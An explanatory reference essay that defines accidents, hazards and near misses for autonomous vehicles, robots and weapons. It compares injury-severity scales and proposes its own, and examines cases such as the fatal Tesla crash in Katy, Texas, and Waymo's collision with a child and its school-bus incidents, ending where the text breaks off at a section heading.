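# Accidents caused by autonomous vehicles, robots and weapons: how severe they can be and what safety assurance should require

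## What counts as an accident of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a vehicle, robot or weapon that, once someone has activated it, chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, some warehouse machines, and certain missiles and air-defence guns. Their failures can cause anything from a scraped bumper to a large number of deaths. Engineers, regulators and armed forces study these events but don't share a vocabulary. For example, a car engineer may not count a scraped bumper as "harm", while for a weapons designer harm is the product's intended effect.

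### The basic terms

A shop worker loads groceries into a delivery robot and types in an address. The robot is autonomous because it then picks its own path along the pavement, waits at kerbs and steers around dogs. If the worker drove it with a joystick, it would be remote-controlled. Engineers call a lift automated because it only follows fixed rules. These distinctions are less clear in practice, and *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats autonomy in weapons as a spectrum with remote control at one end.

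A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. If a robot's camera cannot pick out a thin dog lead at dusk, the hazard is there every evening, even if the robot runs for months without meeting a lead. Whether an engineer would record this as a hazard depends on the standard in use. Koopman and Widen (2024) compare the main standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. In ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, which excludes this case because the camera is working but isn't good enough. ISO 21448, a companion standard, also covers that kind of shortfall.

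An accident is an unintended event that causes injury, death or damage. A near miss is an unintended event that could have caused harm but did not. If a robot rolls into a dog's lead, the event is a near miss when the owner lets go in time, and an accident when the owner holds on, falls and breaks a wrist. The robot does the same thing in both cases, and the outcome depends only on how quickly the owner lets go.

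ISO 26262 counts only physical injury to people, such as a broken wrist, as harm. UL 4600, a safety standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, also counts losses to property, animals and the environment. The wider definition is more useful for machines that share a street with parked motorbikes and dogs.

Severity is how bad the harm is, regardless of how likely it was. A broken wrist is equally severe whether robots break one a day or one a century. Safety engineers sort harms into levels of severity. An event's potential severity is the worst harm it could credibly have caused in slightly different circumstances. If the man had fallen into the road in front of a bus, the same error by the robot would have killed him.

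Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose the robot trips someone once in 50,000 deliveries and leaves a bruise, while a heavier model trips someone once in 5 million deliveries and breaks a hip. The heavier robot has the more severe accidents, but it has the higher risk only if one broken hip is worse than a hundred bruises. Most people would say it is, but that is a judgment they can't make by formula.

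Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. It differs from risk because a robot can be harmless without anyone having grounds to believe so, for example if the company never tested it at dusk. To provide assurance, the company would test the robot around dog leads in poor light, log the near misses, and set out the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk, and what counts as unreasonable depends on a society's moral views. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe" and then show that the system meets that definition.

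They also argue that the established definitions fit some real events badly. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in the way of their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Often the car had stopped in front of a fire engine because it could not handle the situation, and there was no crash. Nobody has proved that any of these incidents injured a person, so those that did no damage are near misses. If a patient had died because of the delay, the event would have been an accident without a collision.

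### Supervised and unsupervised driving

In a supervised car, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when it errs. SAE International, an engineers' association, classes this as Level 2 driving automation. The driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for the driving, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An unsupervised car drives itself, and the people inside have no duty to watch the road. Tesla sells the supervised kind under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It added "Supervised" later, and Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, reports that car experts and regulators had complained that the old name was misleading. The company is also preparing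 two-seat Cybercabs with no steering wheel or pedals, which nobody aboard could supervise. Supervised and unsupervised cars can look and drive the same, but they differ in who has to catch a mistake. This matters under ISO 26262 because how much engineers must do about a hazard depends partly on how well a driver could control it, and an empty car has no driver.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

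The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. According to its 2021 position, a person switches on or launches the weapon, and sensor readings that match a general target profile then trigger the strike. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place.

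The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this version drops "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

The two definitions agree on the essentials. In both, a person activates the weapon, which counts as autonomous if it then selects and attacks targets itself. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a fairly crude device can qualify. The ICRC puts more emphasis on what the user doesn't know, and the Pentagon on what the operator doesn't have to do, but it is hard to think of a weapon that would clearly meet one definition and not the other.

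Readers familiar with autonomous cars can misjudge how supervision affects whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The full 2012 US definition, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they can select and attack targets without further human input. An air-defence gun that can do this is therefore autonomous even with an officer at the stop button. Tesla, by contrast, has said that its driver-assistance features need "fully attentive" drivers and do not make the car autonomous, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

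No international agreement defines autonomous weapons. UNIDIR found no settled definition in 2016, and a decade later Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that still no one in the field can agree on what the term means. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may soon change, or may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine outlet Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

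### Accidents, attacks and intended harm

If a delivery robot injures someone, something has gone wrong. But armies buy weapons to destroy things, so a weapon's accident has to be harm that its users did not intend. UNIDIR defines an accident as a failure in which the weapon harms people its users did not mean to harm, or causes harm at a time or place they did not intend. A missile has had an accident if it sinks a fishing boat instead of the warship its users selected, or if it sinks that warship an hour after a ceasefire begins.

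Whether an event is an accident is a separate question from whether it is lawful. If a commander orders a massacre and an autonomous weapon carries it out, the massacre is a crime, not an accident. Bystander deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted are a harder case because he was not aiming at the bystanders, but the strike went as he expected, so their deaths were not accidental. A failure that hurts nobody, such as a missile falling into empty sea, is not an accident either.

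The published definitions are unclear about hacking. The 2012 directive listed possible causes of failure, and UNIDIR adopted the list, which Human Rights Watch found again in the 2023 text. It includes enemy cyberattacks, jamming and spoofing (feeding a machine false signals) alongside human error and software bugs. This grouping makes sense to an engineer, since the weapon has stopped doing its job whatever the reason. But the difference between an accident and an attack depends on whether anybody wanted the harm. If someone breaks into the delivery robot's controls and drives it at a cyclist, that is an attack. If a thief jams the robot's satellite signal to steal the groceries, and the robot strays into a cycle lane and knocks down a cyclist, that is an accident, because nobody wanted the cyclist to fall, even though a crime set it off. The same is true of a drone that goes off course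 under enemy jamming and comes down on a block of flats that neither side had chosen.

### Hard cases

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and went through the front wall of a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using the self-driving feature. Three days later, Newsday's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the car as using an automated driving feature but said the feature's role was unclear. The crash appeared to be the kind people usually fear with supervised driving, in which the software fails while the person who should catch the failure isn't watching.

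The NTSB reported on 15 July that, according to data from the car, the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The speed limit was 30 mph, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The street ended at a junction where he had to turn right, and the car went straight on. According to court documents summarised in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he did not brake or try to turn away, and investigators found nothing mechanically wrong with the car. They also found that he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". He says he "passed out". Tests for a seizure, a stroke or a heart attack came back negative, and doctors found no alcohol or street drugs. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, which in Texas means reckless killing, and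 the woman's family is suing both him and Tesla.

Nobody has established why the driver pressed the pedal. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* rightly stresses that the preliminary report sets out evidence and does not name a cause. The NTSB said it would examine both the driver's engagement and the system's performance, with a finding on probable cause due 12 to 24 months after it opened the investigation, which means mid-2027 at the earliest, according to TTNews' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. On present evidence, the death was an accident of a car under human control, because the driver was overriding the software while it was switched on. The crash is also the subject of one of the nearly 50 special investigations that the federal road-safety regulator has opened since 2016 into Tesla crashes believed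 to involve driver assistance. The Straits Times puts the deaths in those crashes at about two dozen, but that is not the number of people the software killed.

Koopman and Widen describe real examples of the feared failure, a series of collisions between cars under driver assistance and emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern in which the system did not keep to the conditions it was meant for and did too little to keep drivers watching. Aerospace research that UNIDIR cites found that automation often leaves its human supervisors with less grasp of the situation, and they then have to step in when time is short. Saying that watching was the driver's job is therefore a poor explanation of these crashes. The narrow wording of ISO 26262 nearly supports that defence, since a feature that behaves as its designers intended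 has not malfunctioned. These are accidents of the supervised system, software and driver together, and should be counted separately from those of driverless cars.

If the delivery robot, designed for flat, dry pavements, is used at a ski resort, its brakes could perform exactly to specification and it could still slide down an icy street into a pedestrian. That is plainly an accident, even though nothing broke. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is designed to function its operational design domain. A safety case usually covers only those conditions, so the robot's safety case could be entirely sound and still not cover this accident. That gap mattered less with older machines because a pilot, for example, could keep an aircraft out of weather it couldn't handle. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system has to do this itself. It should refuse to start a trip outside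 its domain, and if conditions change on the way, it should respond in an acceptably safe way, such as by reaching a safe state. Their examples include a robotaxi that drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A weapon may not be able to stop and wait. UNIDIR lists changes in the environment after launch among the possible causes of failure, and a column of refugees could enter a stretch of desert that was empty when the weapon was released.

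In the last case, a person acts on the software's advice. Software marks a vehicle on an officer's screen as a missile launcher, and she has twenty seconds to decide whether to strike. She approves the strike, and the vehicle turns out to be a water tanker. The harm was unintended, so this is an accident, but the weapon was not autonomous under either the ICRC's or the Pentagon's definition, because a human made the decision. UNIDIR warned in 2016 that the usual definition may be too narrow once advisory software becomes closely involved in choosing targets. It also lists automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, among the causes of failure.

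The question has since become more pressing. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", but the same article describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. If the officer in the water tanker case had time, a second source of information and the freedom to refuse, the accident was a human error made on bad advice. If she had none of these, her approval was a formality and the case is close to an autonomous weapon's accident. An investigator would want to know how many recommendations she had seen that month and how many she had turned down.

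## How the severity of an accident is graded

Different fields grade accidents on scales built for different jobs, so the same injury can correctly receive several grades, and a label such as "serious" or "S3" means very little unless you know which scale it came from. If a delivery robot knocks a man down and he breaks his forearm, the police officer who writes the crash report would tick "suspected serious injury", but a trauma coder at the hospital would usually enter the fracture as "moderate". A car engineer would put it in class S1, and some robot researchers would put it in S2 on a scale of their own. If the man missed a day's work, a Pentagon safety engineer would call the injury "marginal".

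The scales also differ in what they grade. Doctors and police officers grade harm that has already happened, while engineers mostly grade in advance the harm that a fault could cause.

### Scales for injured people

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), published by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM), grades single injuries by anatomy. NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Injury scoring* lists the grades from 1 to 6 as minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and maximal, and defines maximal as "currently untreatable". According to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*, coders reserve a 6 for particular injuries and do not assign it just because the patient died, since a patient can die of an injury with a lower grade. They enter a 9 when they know too little about an injury to grade it.

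AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)* recommends that all countries use the latest version of the scale, which dates from 2015. Hospitals in New South Wales still code injuries with the 2005 version as updated in 2008, so two registries can both report "AIS 3" while using different versions of the scale.

Crash victims often have several injuries. The simplest way to summarize them is the Maximum AIS (MAIS), the grade of the worst injury. The Injury Severity Score combines the three worst-injured body regions by squaring the highest grade in each and adding the squares. For example, a chest injury of 4, a leg injury of 3 and a head injury of 2 give 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. Both measures cover only one person's injuries, not the total harm to several people.

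Police officers in the United States use a cruder scale, KABCO, because they have to grade people at the roadside. The letters stand for five classes:

- K, fatal injury: the person dies within 30 days of the crash.
- A, suspected serious injury: any of seven things, which FHWA's *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition* lists as a severe laceration that exposes deeper tissue or causes significant blood loss; a broken or distorted arm or leg; a crush injury; a suspected skull, chest or abdominal injury beyond bruises and minor cuts; second- or third-degree burns over at least 10% of the body; unconsciousness when taken from the scene; and paralysis.
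- B, suspected minor injury: an injury that anyone at the scene can see, such as a bruise, a graze or a lump on the head.
- C, possible injury: the person limps, complains of pain or nausea, or blacked out for a moment, but has no visible wound.
- O, no apparent injury.

The definitions of B, C and O follow the Massachusetts Crash Report Manual's *Injury Status* and its companion list of codes. They use the wording of the fourth edition of the national crash-data guideline, which renamed two classes. A used to be "incapacitating injury" and B "non-incapacitating injury", according to *KABCO Definitions*. The guideline is voluntary and was last updated in 2024, according to *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. States had until April 2019 to adopt the definition of A, so American counts of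 "serious injuries" from before and after that date may not be comparable.

Police officers rate injuries without X-rays, so they can miss some. *Law Enforcement-Based Injury Severity Rating for Injured Pedestrians* (Carolina Center for Health Informatics, 2019) linked North Carolina crash reports with hospital records for the same people. Officers had rated 21 of the pedestrians in its table, about 3%, as uninjured, although all of them appear in a dataset of hospital encounters. A robotaxi crash that the police record as O (no injury) may therefore have hurt somebody. KABCO is fine for sorting a large number of crashes but is a weak basis for a claim about any single one.

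### Scales for cars and robots

Under ISO 26262, car engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular situation, such as brakes failing at a motorway exit, and estimate the injuries that would follow. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the classes as S1 for light and moderate injuries, S2 for severe and life-threatening injuries with survival probable, and S3 for life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain. S0 means no injuries, and S3 also covers deaths, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains. The current edition of the relevant part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision.

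"Survival uncertain" is open to interpretation, so an annex to the standard suggests boundaries based on the AIS. A hazard is classed as S1 if the chance of any injury is above 10%, S2 if the chance of an injury of AIS 3 or worse is above 10%, and S3 if the chance of an AIS 5 or 6 injury is above 10%. So a fault with an 11% chance of critically injuring one passenger is in the same class as one that would certainly kill everyone on a coach.

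Robot researchers use similar codes with different meanings. The experimenters behind *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) swung pendulums of 2.6 and 6.4 kg at pig tissue, which stood in for human hands and fingers, to find out how hard a robot can hit someone before it injures them. They took their injury classes from EN ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery, and added one for no injury:

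- S0: no visible injury, such as pain that subsides.
- S1: a minor reversible injury that needs first aid.
- S2: a reversible injury that needs professional medical attention, such as a fracture.
- S3: an irreversible injury, such as an amputation.
- S4: a fatal injury.

The grade S3 means a lost limb on a robot laboratory's scale but may mean a death on a car maker's. Under ISO 12100, the designer of a machine also considers whether an accident would hurt one person or several. Most of the other scales don't make this distinction, though ISO 12100 has no category above "several".

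In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's transport department, Reed (2022) proposed five levels of collision for slow driverless vehicles such as shuttles. Level 1 is a light touch, such as brushing a kerb, that nobody reports to the police. Level 2 is damage that nobody reports to the police, and level 3 is damage that somebody does report. Level 4 covers possible or slight injuries (MAIS 1 or 2), and level 5 covers everything from MAIS 3 to death. Three of the five levels cover collisions that hurt no one, and level 5 does not separate serious injuries from deaths. The scale would be an odd choice for studying deaths, but it makes some sense for an operator of a few slow shuttles, which may never kill anyone, because the operator can still learn a lot from minor collisions.

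Reed wanted the operator's response to depend on the level. A fatal crash might require stopping the whole operation until investigators know the cause, while a minor rule violation might only need a line in a regular report. He also warned that behaviour too mild to trip a detection threshold can still end in a severe collision in unlucky circumstances.

### Military and aviation scales

The US military uses two scales that look alike. Engineers designing a weapon or vehicle use MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard, to sort hazards by the harm they could cause. The other scale, the mishap classes, is used to sort accidents that have already happened. The dollar limits given below for the mishap classes took effect in October 2019.

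| Injury | MIL-STD-882E category | Or a possible loss of | Mishap class | Or an actual cost of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent total disability | Catastrophic | $10 million or more | A | $2.5 million or more |
| Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Critical | $1 million to under $10 million | B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million |
| At least one lost working day | Marginal | $100,000 to under $1 million | C | $60,000 to under $600,000 |
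| A lesser injury | Negligible | Under $100,000 | D | $25,000 to under $60,000 |

MIL-STD-882E also has criteria for environmental damage. The destruction of a crewed aircraft or a large drone makes a mishap Class A whatever the aircraft's price. Financial loss alone can also put an event in the top class, so the crash of a $30 million drone in an empty desert is a Class A mishap, as is a crash that kills forty soldiers. In the second row, both scales rate the hospitalization of three people as more severe than that of one, but neither scale distinguishes between one death and many.

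Aviation regulators sort the effects of a failure on an aircraft into five classes: no effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or makes the crew a little busier. A major one reduces the margins significantly and may injure people. In a hazardous failure, the crew may be too overloaded to do their jobs reliably, or a relatively small number of occupants other than the flight crew suffer serious or fatal injuries. A catastrophic failure causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Regulators have not said how many people count as a "relatively small number", but their classes separate an accident that kills a passenger or two from one that kills everybody on board, a distinction that neither ISO 26262 nor MIL-STD-882E makes.

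### Scales for AI incidents

Lawmakers and international bodies have started to grade AI failures of every kind, including those of software that controls nothing physical. The EU's AI Act has a single class, the "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

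The Act therefore sets a shorter reporting deadline for a power grid failure than for a pedestrian's death. That is defensible if the deadline is meant to stop harm from spreading, but it also means the deadlines should not be read as a ranking of severity. The Act excludes systems built solely for military use and leaves road vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so its reporting duty covers few of the machines involved in robotaxi or weapon accidents.

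The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a scale with more steps. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system causes actual harm, such as an injury. A "serious AI incident" involves a death or harm of similar gravity. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. The definition of a disaster includes no numerical threshold, so a bus crash that kills twelve people could be a disaster in a village with one ambulance but not in a large city. That distinction is sensible for emergency planning, but it is hard to use for comparing two machines because the grade depends on the town as much as on the accident.

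More recent proposals concentrate on the least severe events. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied cars in Las Vegas driven from a distant control room, with a safety driver aboard who could take over. They graded 183 takeovers by what would probably have happened otherwise, so their scale measures potential severity. They adapted the upper classes from ISO 26262, combining life-threatening injuries and deaths in the top class. They added lower classes for events such as forcing another driver to react, running a red light, or making a passenger uncomfortable. Over about 14,300 km, 104 takeovers fell into the class for milder interference with other traffic or minor violations. Without a takeover, only one event would probably have scratched the car, and one would probably have damaged it significantly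 or hurt someone slightly, so the researchers would have learned almost nothing about their drivers from the four ISO classes alone.

*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers grade psychological harm as well as physical injury. They would use questionnaires and signals such as heart rate to measure a passenger's trust, sense of control, sense of support and ability to predict what the car will do, then estimate severity from the results. The paper's criticism that existing standards neglect psychological harm is fair, since a car can terrify someone without touching anybody. But the proposal will need evidence that heart rate can distinguish lasting harm from brief distress before anyone could compare its grades with those for a physical injury such as a broken arm.

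### The ceiling at one death

Several of these scales reach their top class at a single death, so a crash that kills one person receives the same grade as one that kills three hundred. One death makes a military hazard "catastrophic", and one probable death puts a car fault in S3. American road statistics count a crash as "fatal" if at least one person dies within 30 days of it (NHTSA, 2025).

There are decent reasons why these scales don't separate one death from many. KABCO loses less information than it seems to, because an officer gives each person a letter, so ten deaths appear in the report as ten Ks. Road accidents also rarely kill many people at once, and injuries far outnumber deaths. Reed cites British figures for 2020 of 1,460 deaths, 22,069 serious injuries and 92,055 slight ones. A road scale with fine steps among the injuries and a single class for death suits those numbers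 well. If S3 already leads a car's engineers to take the strictest precautions, adding an S4 for coach crashes might not change what they do.

That last reason is weaker for software that runs in thousands of cars at once. ISO 26262 defines severity as harm to "one or more individuals" in a hazardous event. Koopman and Widen point out that it does not explicitly require engineers to examine how separate hazards are related or to calculate the system's total risk. An engineer can therefore grade every fault correctly under ISO 26262 without estimating how many people one fault might kill. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

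The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. An event that causes one death from radiation is rated at least level 4, and one that causes several is rated at least level 5. Levels 6 and 7 depend on how much radioactive material escapes. Because the steps are so large, an official who misjudges a release by 20% or 30% will usually still choose the right level.

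INES also has an upper limit. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated at its highest level, 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material. Any scale with an upper limit has this problem, so the practical choice is where to set the limit. One death is too low a limit for machines that share one software version or weapons that can fire on a crowd.

### A working scale

The scale used from here on is this reference's own. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and it has no legal force. It grades the actual outcome of one event:

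- Level 1: no injury.
- Level 2: injury, but no death.
- Level 3: one to nine deaths.
- Level 4: ten or more deaths.
- Level 5: ten or more deaths, with destruction that continues or spreads after people try to stop it.

The table applies it to six events and lists the class that each outcome would match in ISO 26262 and MIL-STD-882E. The last two columns are only a comparison, because ISO 26262 doesn't cover guns or airliners and engineers use both standards to grade hazards in advance.

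| Event | Outcome | Working scale | ISO 26262 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi of the company Waymo enters a closed lane | No injury | 1 | S0 | Negligible |
| A Waymo robotaxi strikes a child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injuries | 2 | S1 | Negligible |
| An Uber test car hits a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | 1 death | 3 | S3 | Catastrophic |
| A South African anti-aircraft gun fires on its own side, 2007 | 9 deaths | 3 | S3 | Catastrophic |
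| Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crash, 2018 and 2019 | 189 and 157 deaths | 4 each | S3 | Catastrophic |
| A US warship shoots down Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 deaths | 4 | S3 | Catastrophic |

The two official columns are identical from Tempe downwards. MIL-STD-882E also gives the closed lane and the injured child the same grade if the injury was slight enough. The grades also leave out how severe an accident could have been. A car that strikes a child could have killed her at a higher speed, and an engineer who applied ISO 26262 to that hazard in advance might well have chosen S3.

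The wording of level 5 leaves it unclear whether the 737 MAX crashes qualify. In both, the pilots fought an automatic function that kept pushing the nose down, but they were trying to prevent a crash, and the destruction ended once the aircraft hit the ground or the sea. The second crash is better explained by the authorities' delay in grounding the fleet than by the first accident spreading, since the crashes stopped after the grounding. Iran Air 655 is easier to classify. Officers on the ship mistook the airliner for a warplane and decided to fire, and the missiles worked as intended. It belongs in the table as an unintended engagement, an attack on something the commanders did not mean to attack, even though a human made the decision.

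The number of deaths in an accident is separate from the loss of control, because a machine can kill hundreds of people while it responds to its operators' commands. According to early press accounts, an officer tried to shut down the South African gun while it was firing and could not. If that is right, people lost control of the gun more completely than the captain of the American warship lost control of his weapon, yet the gun killed nine people and the warship's missiles killed 290. Even a machine that no longer responds to its operators will harm nobody if no one is in its line of fire.

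The working scale combines deaths and control into one number. With nine deaths, the gun accident is at level 3. If the officer's account is true, one more death among the wounded soldiers would have moved it straight to level 5, even though the gun, the fault and the attempt to stop it would have been the same. A scale with separate numbers for deaths and control would avoid this, but it would be harder to remember and to use in a table. Where the loss of control matters, a report has to describe it as well as grade it.

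The boundary at ten deaths is partly arbitrary. It follows the habit of counting in tens, and a boundary at eight would have worked about as well and moved the gun accident up a level. A boundary at the first death seems more natural, but it still requires a choice about how long after an accident a death counts. KABCO, for example, does not classify an injury as fatal (K) if the person dies of it more than 30 days after the crash. The scale is also coarse in other places. Level 2 covers everything from a bruise to paralysis, a range where the AIS is far more informative, and level 4 has no upper limit, so twelve deaths and twelve thousand would get the same grade.

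## What minor incidents and near misses reveal

A robotaxi that brushes a kerb and one that drives at speed through a closed freeway lane without hitting anything are both at level 1 of the working scale, but the freeway incident has greater potential severity. Regulators have begun to act on potential severity. In November 2026 California stopped Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, from driving on the state's freeways over errors that had injured nobody.

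### Estimating how bad an event could have been

To estimate potential severity, an investigator considers what the same machine error could have done in different circumstances. Suppose a delivery robot rolls off the kerb against a red light and crosses an empty road. The investigator asks how fast traffic usually moves there, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. She also asks who was nearby, who would have been there an hour earlier or later, and what prevented harm. If the robot's sensors were tracking the road and it would have stopped for a car, one safeguard was still working. Otherwise, the event stayed at level 1 only because the road happened to be empty.

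The potential harm also has to be credible. A reasonable limit is to change only what varies from day to day at that spot, such as the traffic, the light and the number of people nearby. An investigator who also allows for a coach swerving to miss the robot and going off a bridge will put nearly every event at level 4. Two careful investigators can still differ by a level, so they should record which circumstances they changed.

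### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old pupil who was crossing the street midblock in a school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*). The girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, which puts the accident at level 2.

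Waymo presented the collision as evidence of its software's safety. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). It also said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking made the impact much less severe.

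The comparison seems to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. As a rough estimate, if the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible rate for hard braking on a dry road, it needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At the same rate, the hypothetical human braked for only about 1.3 metres before hitting the girl at 14 mph, which means he reacted about 0.3 seconds later than the car. If he had been driving at 12 mph because there were children everywhere, he would have stopped before reaching her, even with the slower reaction.

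Waymo's figures therefore support the claim that the car reacted fast, but they don't show whether it was going too fast beforehand. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will investigate whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with a crossing guard and other children around, and how it behaved after the impact. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists that agency's own investigation as ongoing.

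The arithmetic also shows how severe the collision could have been. If the girl had run out 3.6 metres closer to the car, it would have hit her at the full 17 mph, with about eight times the energy. A serious injury would have been fairly likely, and a death is plausible when an SUV hits a small child, so the potential severity is level 3. That was avoided partly because the car braked and partly because the girl happened to run out a few metres farther away.

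### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, after a media report from Atlanta, NHTSA opened its first investigation of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for a bus on 22 September, then drove around its front and down its whole left side while pupils were getting off on the right. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

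Waymo traced the problem to a software release that it had deployed widely in mid-September, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Because of the change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and said it had already updated all of them between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 police citations and no collisions, and argued that the sensors that detect and avoid pedestrians had kept working throughout.

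The Austin school district had a longer list of 19 incidents, which Topka (2025) cited in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a 24 November email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo. Five of them came after Waymo had assured officials that it had updated the software, according to the district's letter, as reported by The Robot Report. In one, a car passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. By 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Both counts can be right, since Waymo counted only the citations it attributed to this one fault. That would mean some of the passings had another cause.

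One such cause was a remote assistant's mistake, which affected a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils, and it sent an assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers do this too. Nobody crashed. But a software patch for the September fault could not have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

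On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The higher count after the update does not show that incidents became more frequent, because the two periods differ in length. The first known incident from the faulty release came eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there were ten incidents in those eight weeks and eleven in about forty school weeks afterwards, the weekly rate fell by nearly 80%. The update did not eliminate the incidents, but outsiders cannot tell whether it failed or partly worked, because NHTSA's notice gives neither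 the counts for each period nor the miles driven.

Each of these incidents could have killed at least one child, but the actual severity, as far as anyone has reported, was level 1.

### Entering closed freeway lanes

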